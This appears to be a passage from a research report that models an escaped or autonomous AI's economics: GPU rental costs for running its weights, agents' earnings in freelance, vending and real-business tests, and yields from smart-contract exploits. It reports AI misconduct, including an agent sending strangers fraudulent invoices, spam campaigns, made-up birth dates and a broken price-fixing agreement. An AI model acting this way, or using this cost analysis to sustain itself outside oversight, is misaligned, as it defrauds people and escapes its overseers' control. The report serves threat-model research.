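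Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes (TB). Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives the actual file size as 1.56 TB, because some parts of the model take more space per parameter. A standard GPU server holds eight chips. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory, about 25 GB too little, so the smallest single server that can run the model has eight B300s, with 2,304 GB. The model uses some of the remaining space as working memory for each task it is running.

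The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes the previous version, which is the same size and consists mostly of 896 "experts", or sub-networks. That version uses 16 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. But all 896 have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. This design makes tokens cheap for a company with heavy traffic, but an actor with a single task must still rent enough memory for the whole model.

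### What the chips cost

Advertised prices are the easiest to find. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median price across providers in November 2026 for chips rented on demand, without a long commitment. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a separate estimate for 28 November. All prices below are in dollars per chip per hour.

| Chip | Memory | Median advertised price (Sarı) | Nebius, from 1 October (TMTPost) | Implied price (EconoTimes) |
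|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | $1.94 | – | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.92 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $4.61 | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | 192 GB | $7.99 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $9.32 | $9.50 | $10.85 |

Sources differ by as much as half on the price of the same chip. Customers can also pay less than the advertised price. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the advertised median for an H100 at $3.53 an hour, compared with the $2.74 customers paid. The largest cloud companies charge much more than the median. Laurent (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, found that a server with eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour at Amazon and $88.49 at Google, or about $7 and $11 per chip.

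Spot capacity costs about 46% less than on-demand capacity from the same provider, but the provider can take it back at any time, which makes it a risky way to run a large model. Spheron points out that when a model is spread over eight chips, losing one stops the whole model, and the model's 1.56 TB then has to load again.

Rents rose during 2026. In October, Nebius raised its prices for selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The previous section assumed that an escaped model's hardware costs would fall by 30% a year. That can still happen if the actor moves to newer chips that do more work per dollar, but an actor that stayed on H100s at Nebius would have paid more.

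Money may not be enough to get the chips. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings, though some of the others did not show their stock status. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described "almost no availability" in early 2026. Providers may also refuse to rent to a customer they can't identify, as a later section explains.

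### Three sizes of model

The table uses Sarı's median prices and a month of 730 hours.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1.94 | $1,400 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $7.84 | $5,700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s | $74.56 | $54,000 |

In May, Air and colleagues put the first two at $1–2 and $5–8 an hour, so November prices are near the top of both ranges. The 27-billion-parameter model may be able to run on a consumer card instead of a data-centre chip. Air and colleagues say it is small enough for a card such as the RTX 5090, which rents for a median of $0.72 an hour, but they didn't test it on one.

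An actor could rent a server for only a few hours at a time, but it would pay the starting costs each time. Spheron estimates that it takes 50 minutes to get K3 running on a group of four H100 servers, mostly to download the weights. If the B300 server took as long, the actor would pay $62 in rent before the model wrote anything. The actor would also need about 1.7 TB of fast disk space. Some cloud companies charge for data that leaves their network, so moving to another provider can also cost money. At an illustrative 10 cents per gigabyte, copying out 1.56 TB would cost $156, or about two hours' rent. These extra costs are small compared with a month's rent but large compared with the cost of a single task.

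### From hourly rent to a price per token

If a server costs *P* dollars an hour and can write *r* tokens a second, and the actor uses a share *U* of that capacity, a million tokens cost

1,000,000 × *P* / (3,600 × *r* × *U*).

Spheron measured Kimi K3.1 Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs. With 64 requests running at once, the model generated 2,073 tokens a second, or about 7.5 million an hour. Spheron calculated a cost of $6.65 per million output tokens at the rent it paid on 8 November, which implies a rent of about $49.60 an hour for the server. At the median advertised rent, a million output tokens cost $10.

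| Share of capacity used | Cost per million at $49.60 an hour | Cost per million at $74.56 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.65 | $10 |
| 50% | $13.30 | $20 |
| 10% | $66.50 | $100 |

A server can be this underused even when it is never idle. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans AI, a small company that hosts open-weight models, reports a measurement by another firm, Wafer. K3 wrote 172 tokens a second for a single user on eight B300s, about 8% of the rate Spheron measured with 64 requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests differed in other ways, but it implies that one agent using the server alone around the clock would pay about $120 per million output tokens.

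Using unsuitable chips can raise the cost per token far more than leaving chips idle. K3 will also run on 32 H100s, which have enough memory but can't process its half-byte weights directly. In one deployment that Spheron describes, four simultaneous requests together produced 14 tokens a second. At that rate, a million output tokens would cost about $1,400 at Spheron's spot price of $70.40 an hour for all 32 chips. Newer chips cost more per hour but can still be cheaper per token. When Umans AI ran K3, it got about three times as many tokens from each B300 as from each B200, and the median rent for a B300 is only 17% higher.

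### Compared with the API price

Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as it costs to produce them on a fully used server at the median rent. But an API customer also pays for input tokens, so a fair comparison has to include both charges.

Umans AI tested a single server with eight B300s, using requests with 8,192 tokens of new input and 1,000 tokens of output. The server generated 552 tokens a second with 16 requests at once, the most it could handle while keeping each user's speed acceptable, and 907 when pushed harder. At K3.1 Pro's API prices, an hour of that work would cost $52 at the lower speed and $86 at the higher one. Renting the server for an hour costs $75 at the median price in both cases, so renting at that price saves money only if the server runs close to its limit all the time.

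Agents re-read far more text than this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists cached text at $0.20 per million tokens, a 90% discount. At these rates, each run of the 100-step agent from the section on task costs would cost about $7.39. A day's rent for the server is $1,789, enough for 242 such runs through the API. To complete that many runs in a day, the server would have to process about 77,000 tokens a second, including re-read text.

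That is near the limit of what eight B300s can do. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a test that replays real coding-agent sessions, in which most tokens are also cached text. Its figures imply that eight chips handle about 49,000 tokens a second when each user gets output at 50 tokens a second, and about 100,000 in the fastest configuration. The test's mix of tokens differs from the example's, so the break-even point could be somewhat higher or lower.

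Comparing output prices alone ($120 on rented hardware, $10 through the API) overstates how much a lone agent saves by using the API. In the example, 72% of the API bill is for re-reading earlier text, which a rented server can keep in memory and reuse at little extra cost. But the agent pays rent even while it waits for a command to finish or a client to reply, when an API customer would pay nothing.

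Customers who can wait get a further discount. Moonshot AI bills batch requests, which need no immediate answer, at 60% of the standard price, and the hosting company Doubleword offers K3 overnight at half its real-time price. An agent can't use these discounts for a long chain of steps, because it needs each answer before it can take the next step. The discounts suit large numbers of independent jobs, which would also best fill a rented server.

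### Why a large provider pays less

The chips have to read the active weights from memory to write a token. Running many requests together, called batching, can let them share much of that reading, so total output rises much faster than the cost. Batching stops helping when the chips run out of computing power or working memory, and long before then each user's text starts to arrive more slowly.

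SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off for K3. The costs below use the November median rent of $9.32 per B300 instead of the rents it assumed. They are averages over all tokens, most of which are cached input, so they aren't comparable with the output prices above.

| Output speed for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens a second | 2,027 | $1.28 |
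| 100 tokens a second | 4,051 | $0.64 |
| 50 tokens a second | 6,083 | $0.43 |
| 30 tokens a second | 7,855 | $0.33 |

A provider with thousands of customers can keep its batches full most of the day and use larger groups of chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. With that many, a provider can assign some chips to read input and others to write output, two tasks that need different things from the hardware. Umans AI split these tasks between two B300 servers and reached 1,163 output tokens a second, with every user getting at least 32. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) attributes that model's low cost, $0.156 per million output tokens, to racks of 72 chips joined by fast links.

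Large companies also pay less for the chips. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for the biggest cloud companies and $3.00 at retail, a quarter to a third of the advertised median in November. Long commitments account for part of the difference. Sarı's median for a reserved B300 is $5.02 an hour, but an actor with uncertain income and no legal identity would struggle to get a long-term contract.

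### When renting is the better choice

The cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026) concludes that hosting K3 pays only at sustained high volume, and advises most teams to buy K3 through an API and host smaller models for their routine work. The measurements above support this advice, but the volume needed depends heavily on rent. At the $49.60 an hour that Spheron paid, the server in Umans AI's test would roughly match the API's price with only 16 requests at once.

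An autonomous actor could use a rented server's full capacity by running many copies of itself. Once it has paid for the server, a few dozen extra copies add almost nothing to the bill until the server reaches its limit, whereas an API customer pays for every extra attempt. Renting therefore favours making many attempts in parallel, provided the actor can tell which attempt succeeded. It also needs enough work to keep the copies busy, since the server costs the same whether or not they find paying jobs.

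Price may not determine whether an actor rents hardware or uses an API. An actor that expects API providers to cut it off might pay much more per token to avoid depending on them. An actor that ran its model on stolen machines would pay no rent but would face other costs and risks, which a later section covers.

### What a stolen frontier model would need

Companies haven't published the sizes of the leading closed models, so nobody outside them can work out exactly what the hardware to run a stolen one would cost. Air and colleagues say only that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware than the open-weight models they tested. Comparing closed models with Kimi K3.1 Pro can still give rough limits on the cost.

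Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index in October, when Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a model of that size can roughly match the two closed models, at least on benchmarks. If the closed models were about the same size and used about half a byte per parameter, each would fit on a single server with eight B300s, which rents for about $54,000 a month.

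The leading closed models cost between two times (Claude Opus 5.5) and five times (GPT-6 Astra) as much per token as K3.1 Pro. If price rose in proportion to size, they would have between 5.6 and 14 trillion parameters and need two to four such servers, at about $110,000 to $220,000 a month. Price is weak evidence of size, because a leading company can charge a larger margin than Moonshot, and because the price of a token depends more on the number of active parameters than on the total held in memory.

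A single rack of 72 B300s is a plausible upper limit. It has over 20 TB of memory, enough for a model ten times the size of K3.1 Pro at the same space per parameter. At the median price per chip, it would rent for about $670 an hour, or $490,000 a month. Buying such a rack costs between $3 million and $6.5 million, according to estimates collected by IntuitionLabs. If the stolen weights took up one byte per parameter, these memory requirements would roughly double, unless the actor compressed the weights first.

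Running a model across several servers is also harder than renting them. When Umans AI first spread K3 over two B200 servers, the system could reliably handle only two agent sessions at a time, and with four or eight it stopped making progress. Sixteen B200s cost about $128 an hour at the median price. Umans AI could use public software that supported K3 from the day Moonshot released it. A thief with a secret model might have to write equivalent software or steal it along with the weights, and any delay would be expensive once the rental had started. A capable model could probably do much of that programming itself, but it would need hardware to run on while it worked.

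## What an AI agent can earn by lawful work

An autonomous actor has to keep paying for rented chips or API tokens, and lawful work is the source of income that others have the least reason to cut off. AI agents can already do some paid jobs, but they have struggled to make a profit. In two tests in the second half of 2026, agents ran 22 real businesses by themselves, and all 22 lost money.

Claims about what agents earn come from different settings. In simulations, the customers are software and no money changes hands. In many real businesses, humans do part of the work, such as stocking shelves. The best evidence comes from agents that must find real customers without help, although even in those tests researchers supplied the bank accounts.

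### From a sale to the next token

Qu and colleagues expect customers to pay into the agent's cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with its secret key can control without proving their identity. The agent would then spend the money at services that accept cryptocurrency, such as some cloud providers and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. It would also keep a reserve for periods when it earns too little. New payment standards, such as Google's AP2, could let software authorise purchases without a human.

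Over a given period, the agent supports itself if its expected revenue is at least

*C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>,

which are its costs for inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

As an example of real earnings, Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly 10 cents per post. They give no costs, but if each post took 2,000 output tokens, the writing would cost roughly $40 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $200 with GPT-6 Astra at current API prices.

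Running an agent around the clock would use up most of the income even with a cheap model. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, or $168 a week, which would leave $32 for everything else. Renting a single A100 chip for a week costs about $326 at the November median, more than the blog brought in.

The developer may also want a share. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to use a wallet that the developer can draw on, or to pass the developer part of any surplus, because this gives developers a reason to build such agents. Either arrangement leaves the agent with less money for growth.

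### Freelance projects

In February 2025, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark tested models on 1,488 software jobs for which human freelancers had been paid $1 million in total. The jobs included writing code and choosing between other people's proposals. The benchmark credited a model with the fee for each job it got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about $400,000 in hypothetical earnings.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth $600. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a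 paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on which the best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June 2026, and stronger models released since would probably do better.

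The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models. The table compares these caps with what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid $600 for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

| Model | Automation rate | Average income per attempt | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
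| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

Most projects finished below the cap, so the average cost was lower than the figure in the last column, and the models may have been close to covering their inference costs. But the income column is based on the assumption that the projects they completed were worth as much as the average project. An agent would also have to pay for other resources that the test provided, such as an A100, which would cost about $47 for the full 24 hours allowed per project.

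An agent could do better by choosing its jobs. In METR's tests, models' success rates fell as software tasks got longer, but on the index they did not fall as projects got longer. The kind of work mattered more. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. An agent that took only the work it was good at could have a much higher success rate than 15.8%, though it would have fewer jobs available.

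An agent would still need to know when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold using older models. The judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while humans had accepted only 8.3%. If an agent sent only the projects this judge accepted, about 44% of them would satisfy the client, even if the judge never rejected good work. In one project that shows how a judge can go wrong, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

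The benchmark also leaves out getting the job, which is the hardest part of freelancing for a newcomer. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the benchmark's tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply full automation of a profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want, handle changes and collect payment.

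### A simulated year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, tests how well a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and must find suppliers, negotiate their prices, set its own and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

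On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 at the end of the year, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged $8,314. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. But nobody has shown that a person can do this in practice.

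Inference is a large expense at this scale. Andon Labs reports that a model typically writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a run. At Astra's list price, that much output would cost $3,000 to $5,000, a fifth to a third of its gain for the year. Renting a server to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month would cost $54,000, more than three times Astra's gain for the year.

The simulation also supplies the customers. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, so a model can succeed without persuading strangers to visit a new website.

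### Real shops with human staff

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a modified Claude model called Claudius run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic made the project public in June 2025. The shop lost money over time, partly because, according to Anthropic, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, before costs. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), which summarizes the company's own account, reports that leading models could run the machines at a profit by the end of 2025. But a profit on snacks may not cover the cost of the model's tokens, and people still had to do the physical work.

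Larger shops have been harder. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Luna had $60,000 left, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of its tokens, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

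The shop does not show what an AI can do alone, because Luna hires people to serve customers and handle the goods. One worker told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store". Rent and wages also make a physical shop an expensive way to test an agent that could sell something online.

### Businesses that agents ran alone

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removed most of the human help. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own design, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

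| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss before inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. Its businesses turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours, because it took the 24-hour rule very literally. Fable came closest to running working businesses. It sold energy-code reports to builders for $316 in total and same-day funeral programmes for $338.

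Advertising was Fable's main problem. Fable spent about $1,710 on adverts that brought in $698, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, so the businesses would have nearly broken even before inference costs. Eleven sales are too few to measure a purchase rate precisely, and 77 hours is a short time to launch a business and improve its adverts. The run also began on 30 November, when demand for Christmas products is unusually high.

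Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a similar test that measured the cost of inference. Seven models each had $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. None made a sale. Together they spent about $360 on real-world purchases and $2,800 on inference. The inference came to $400 per model, even though almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. At the same rate, the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test would have used over $6,000 of inference, more than twice their combined loss of $2,742. This is a rough estimate because the models and harnesses differed.

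The agents struggled most to find customers. Their seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. The agents also sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. When an email provider blocked its messages, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,350 in invoices for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. The agent had been told only to make as much money as possible. An agent that needs income to survive could face similar pressure to turn to fraud when honest selling fails.

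Starting with an existing product did not make the agent profitable in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and lost $447 in 24 hours, with no new revenue. The only money that left its accounts was $99.50 for 50 paid testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app. Most of the remaining loss was presumably the cost of inference.

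### Trading, forecasting and publicity

Trading needs no clients, which makes it attractive for an agent that struggles to find any. Qu and colleagues cite several systems that trade shares and cryptocurrency, but no record of one covering its costs. A trading agent needs starting capital, and it competes with professional firms that already use software. Forecasting contests don't require starting capital, but the prize money is fixed and often arrives months after the forecast, and the organisers need to know whom to pay.

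Some agents have obtained cryptocurrency through publicity. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC headline that called it a "crypto millionaire", and they note that most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, tokens whose value comes mainly from online attention. Few agents can become famous this way, and a platform can end the income by changing its rules.

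The table separates the main results by how much of the work the agent did. Only the Bottleneck Labs figures include inference.

| Setting | Test | Income | Result or known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real payment | Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 | About $95 per attempt at the average fee | Up to $150 of inference per attempt |
| Simulated | Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | $15,015 gain in a year | Output tokens worth $3,000–5,000 |
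| Real, with human staff | Andon Market | Less than token costs | $40,000 of starting money gone in five months |
| Real, human help unclear | Benavides' blog posts | About $200 in a week | Not reported |
| Real, agent alone with accounts supplied | Make Me a Million-Bench | $826 from 15 businesses | $2,742 lost before inference |
| Real, agent alone with accounts supplied | Bottleneck Labs, seven models | $0 | About $3,160 lost |

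### Accounts, reputation and falling prices

Better models will probably write better adverts and complete more freelance projects, but some obstacles don't depend on skill. Opening an account usually requires a legal person who can accept a contract. In Andon Labs' test, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, while Gemini twice made one up. An agent may get through a sign-up form with a false answer, but the provider can close the account if someone checks.

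Accounts give an agent access to customers. All 12 sales in Andon Labs' test came through Google Ads, so an agent that could not open an advertising account would have lost every one. GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble even with accounts that Bottleneck Labs had set up for it. Bot checks kept it off discussion sites, including a patient support forum where it had to ask the founder to post for it. Its attempts to advertise with Apple and Meta failed, and faults in two payment card services stopped it from paying by card.

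A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent take payment only from customers willing to pay that way. Someone who urgently needs funeral programmes will expect to use a card. Freelance platforms and advertising networks generally pay a named person or company, so an agent working through them needs one to receive the money, and whoever holds the account can keep it.

A new seller has no reviews, so it may have to accept low fees at first. At Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, an agent that accepted every kind of project would disappoint about five clients in six, and their reviews would make it harder to get the next job. An agent can start again under a new name, but it loses any good reviews too. The agent running on Grok 4.5 damaged its business within days by emailing job seekers so often that one of them started a public discussion about the spam.

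Success could also bring prices down. Suppose a human charges $100 for a job that an agent can do for $20, including the cost of failed attempts. The first agent could charge $80 and keep $60. But anyone else can run the same model, and each competitor can win work by charging slightly less, until the price approaches $20. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

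An autonomous actor would be at a disadvantage in such a market because companies can use their own bank accounts, buy tokens at a discount and point to satisfied customers. If a job costs them $20 and the actor $25, the market price may settle where only the companies make money. Qu and colleagues expect the strongest pressure on pay in entry-level and mid-level remote software work, because it comes in separate pieces that are easy to check. Those features also make it the work best suited to an agent.

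Qu and colleagues answer that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time, and that falling inference costs will make more kinds of work worthwhile. This is plausible for an agent that finds a niche before others do. But competitors' inference costs fall too, so lower costs help the agent only until it has to cut its prices to match theirs.

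## What an AI agent could gain by stealing money

The agents that ran their own businesses failed mainly because they could not find customers. An agent that steals does not need customers, and it can receive stolen cryptocurrency in a wallet that no bank has to approve. But it has to search many targets to find one worth robbing, often in competition with other thieves, and banks, exchanges and police try to recover the money.

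The best measurements of both the cost and the yield of theft come from attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to their code. They run on a blockchain, a shared public record of who owns what. A flaw in the code can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. Researchers can copy a blockchain, let a model attack the copy and count what it would have taken, without touching real funds.

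### Replaying real thefts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw in a contract and write a program that used it to take money. Ten models, with eight attempts each per contract, together reproduced 207 of the thefts, worth $550.1 million in simulation.

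Almost all of that money came from thefts that may have appeared in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of the 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Those 19 were worth at most $4.6 million, less than 1% of the total.

Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average. The amounts vary this much because a theft's revenue depends mostly on how much money the contract holds, which has little to do with how hard the contract is to break. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a theft's revenue and the complexity of the contract's code. A model that finds twice as many flaws may therefore earn hardly any more, or a hundred times more if one of the flaws is in a contract that holds a lot of money.

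How much an agent can steal also depends on how thoroughly it exploits a flaw. On one of the two rich contracts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw, because Opus looked for all the money the flaw exposed. A benchmark that recorded only success or failure would have scored them equally.

None of these sums is profit. Every contract in the benchmark was known to have a flaw, so the agents spent nothing searching sound ones. They also started with a million ether or a million BNB, depending on the blockchain. At 2025 prices, the ether was worth billions of dollars and the BNB at least hundreds of millions. A real thief would have to own or borrow whatever capital a theft required. Nobody in the simulation competed for the money or tried to recover it.

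### Searching for new flaws

A second experiment included the cost of searching. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model checked each contract once, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Only GPT-5's costs are available.

| | Whole search | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $3,694 | $1,847 |
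| Inference cost | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Surplus | $218 | $109 |

Checking a contract cost only $1.22 on average, but GPT-5 had to check more than 1,400 contracts for each flaw it found. The surplus was so small that the search would have lost money if the thief could spend less than 94% of the takings. The surplus also came from just two flaws. If a search of this size finds two flaws on average, and finds them at random, about one search in seven will find none and lose the whole $3,476.

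The amount a thief could take depended on timing. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test, but almost $19,000 in June, when the contract's tokens were easier to sell. While the researchers were arranging to rescue that money, an anonymous "white-hat" hacker recovered and returned it. Four days after the models found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A thief who ran the same search a week later might have missed that money and lost nearly $1,000 overall.

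The thief could not earn much more by repeating the search the next day, because it would mostly cover the same contracts. The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts that people had put on one blockchain in six months, and kept only the 2,849 that had enough money, recent trading and published code. To earn more, the thief would have to search other blockchains, wait for new contracts or use a model that could find flaws GPT-5 had missed.

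Searching has become cheaper since then. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by about 70%. If the cost of the search fell 4.7-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for software repairs, it would be about $570 by December 2026, and the same two flaws would yield a comfortable profit. But searching has become cheaper for everyone else too, so fewer easy flaws are likely to remain for a newcomer.

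### What newer models can take

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, ran an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from 2026, all more recent than the models' training data. With eight attempts per contract, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million. Most of the difference came from contracts that other models could not exploit at all. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit one of them, called makina.

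Since Opus 4.5, the total taken by the newest Anthropic model had doubled every 0.7 months on average. This trend can't last, because another year of it would bring the total to about $5 trillion, more than twice the $2.08 trillion that CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) gives as the value of all cryptocurrency in December 2026. The total also covers only 12 contracts, so it jumps whenever a model breaks into one of the richer ones. Mythos Preview has now broken into all 12, so a better model could raise the total only by taking more from each. The result is strong evidence that a leading model can exploit most flawed contracts it is pointed at, but it gives no new figure for the cost of finding such contracts.

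OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a separate benchmark, built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 serious flaws in 40 security audits. Agents try to find the flaws, repair them or use them to steal a contract's funds. On the stealing task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

Agents did better at stealing than at finding or repairing flaws. OpenAI attributes this to theft's explicit goal, which lets an agent keep trying until the money is gone. Such feedback makes extra inference worthwhile. Agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, which is a serious failing in an audit but not in a theft, because theft requires only one flaw.

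The 71% probably overstates success against important contracts. All the flaws were already public, so models may have seen them in training, and OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts get far more scrutiny than those in the test. The test also leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing or involve more than one blockchain.

### What human thieves take from cryptocurrency firms

Real thefts are even more unequal than the simulated ones. *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, with total losses of $972 million. The mean loss was $4.7 million, but the median was only $219,000. Even the median loss would be enough to rent a server for Kimi K3.1 Pro for about four months. The count may miss the smallest thefts, so the median for all successful thefts is probably lower.

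Flaws in smart contracts accounted for 125 of the 207 hacks but a small share of the losses. About 76% of the losses came from the 15% of hacks in which thieves compromised the systems, passwords or secret keys that control funds. These hacks took an average of roughly $24 million each, or between $5 million and $6 million without the two largest. SCONE-bench and EVMbench therefore test for the most common kind of theft but not the most lucrative.

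An attack on a firm's systems is more like AISI's tests on simulated networks, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, a trivial expense compared with takings in the millions. But nobody was defending AISI's networks, and firms that hold large sums have strong reasons to watch theirs. The success rate against such firms is unknown, and it affects the expected yield far more than the cost of inference does.

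A single exceptional month can change the annual total. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Chainalysis, another tracing company, estimated the 2025 total at over $3.4 billion, with about 59% going to North Korea. For 2026, *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives $8.74 billion by the start of November, and *Hackers Stole a Record $9.2 Billion of Crypto This Year* (Daodu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. At least 70% of either total came in October alone, if CoinLab's figure of $6.48 billion for that month is right. Losses fell to $268.8 million in November, and one French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, bore about half of them.

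An agent would usually earn less than the average, because state-backed groups take most of the money in a typical year through a few operations against well-chosen targets.

### Fraud and ransom

Most cybercrime depends on deceiving or threatening people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Investment scams, which persuade victims to put money into fake schemes, cost the most. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer and gets someone to send a payment to the wrong account.

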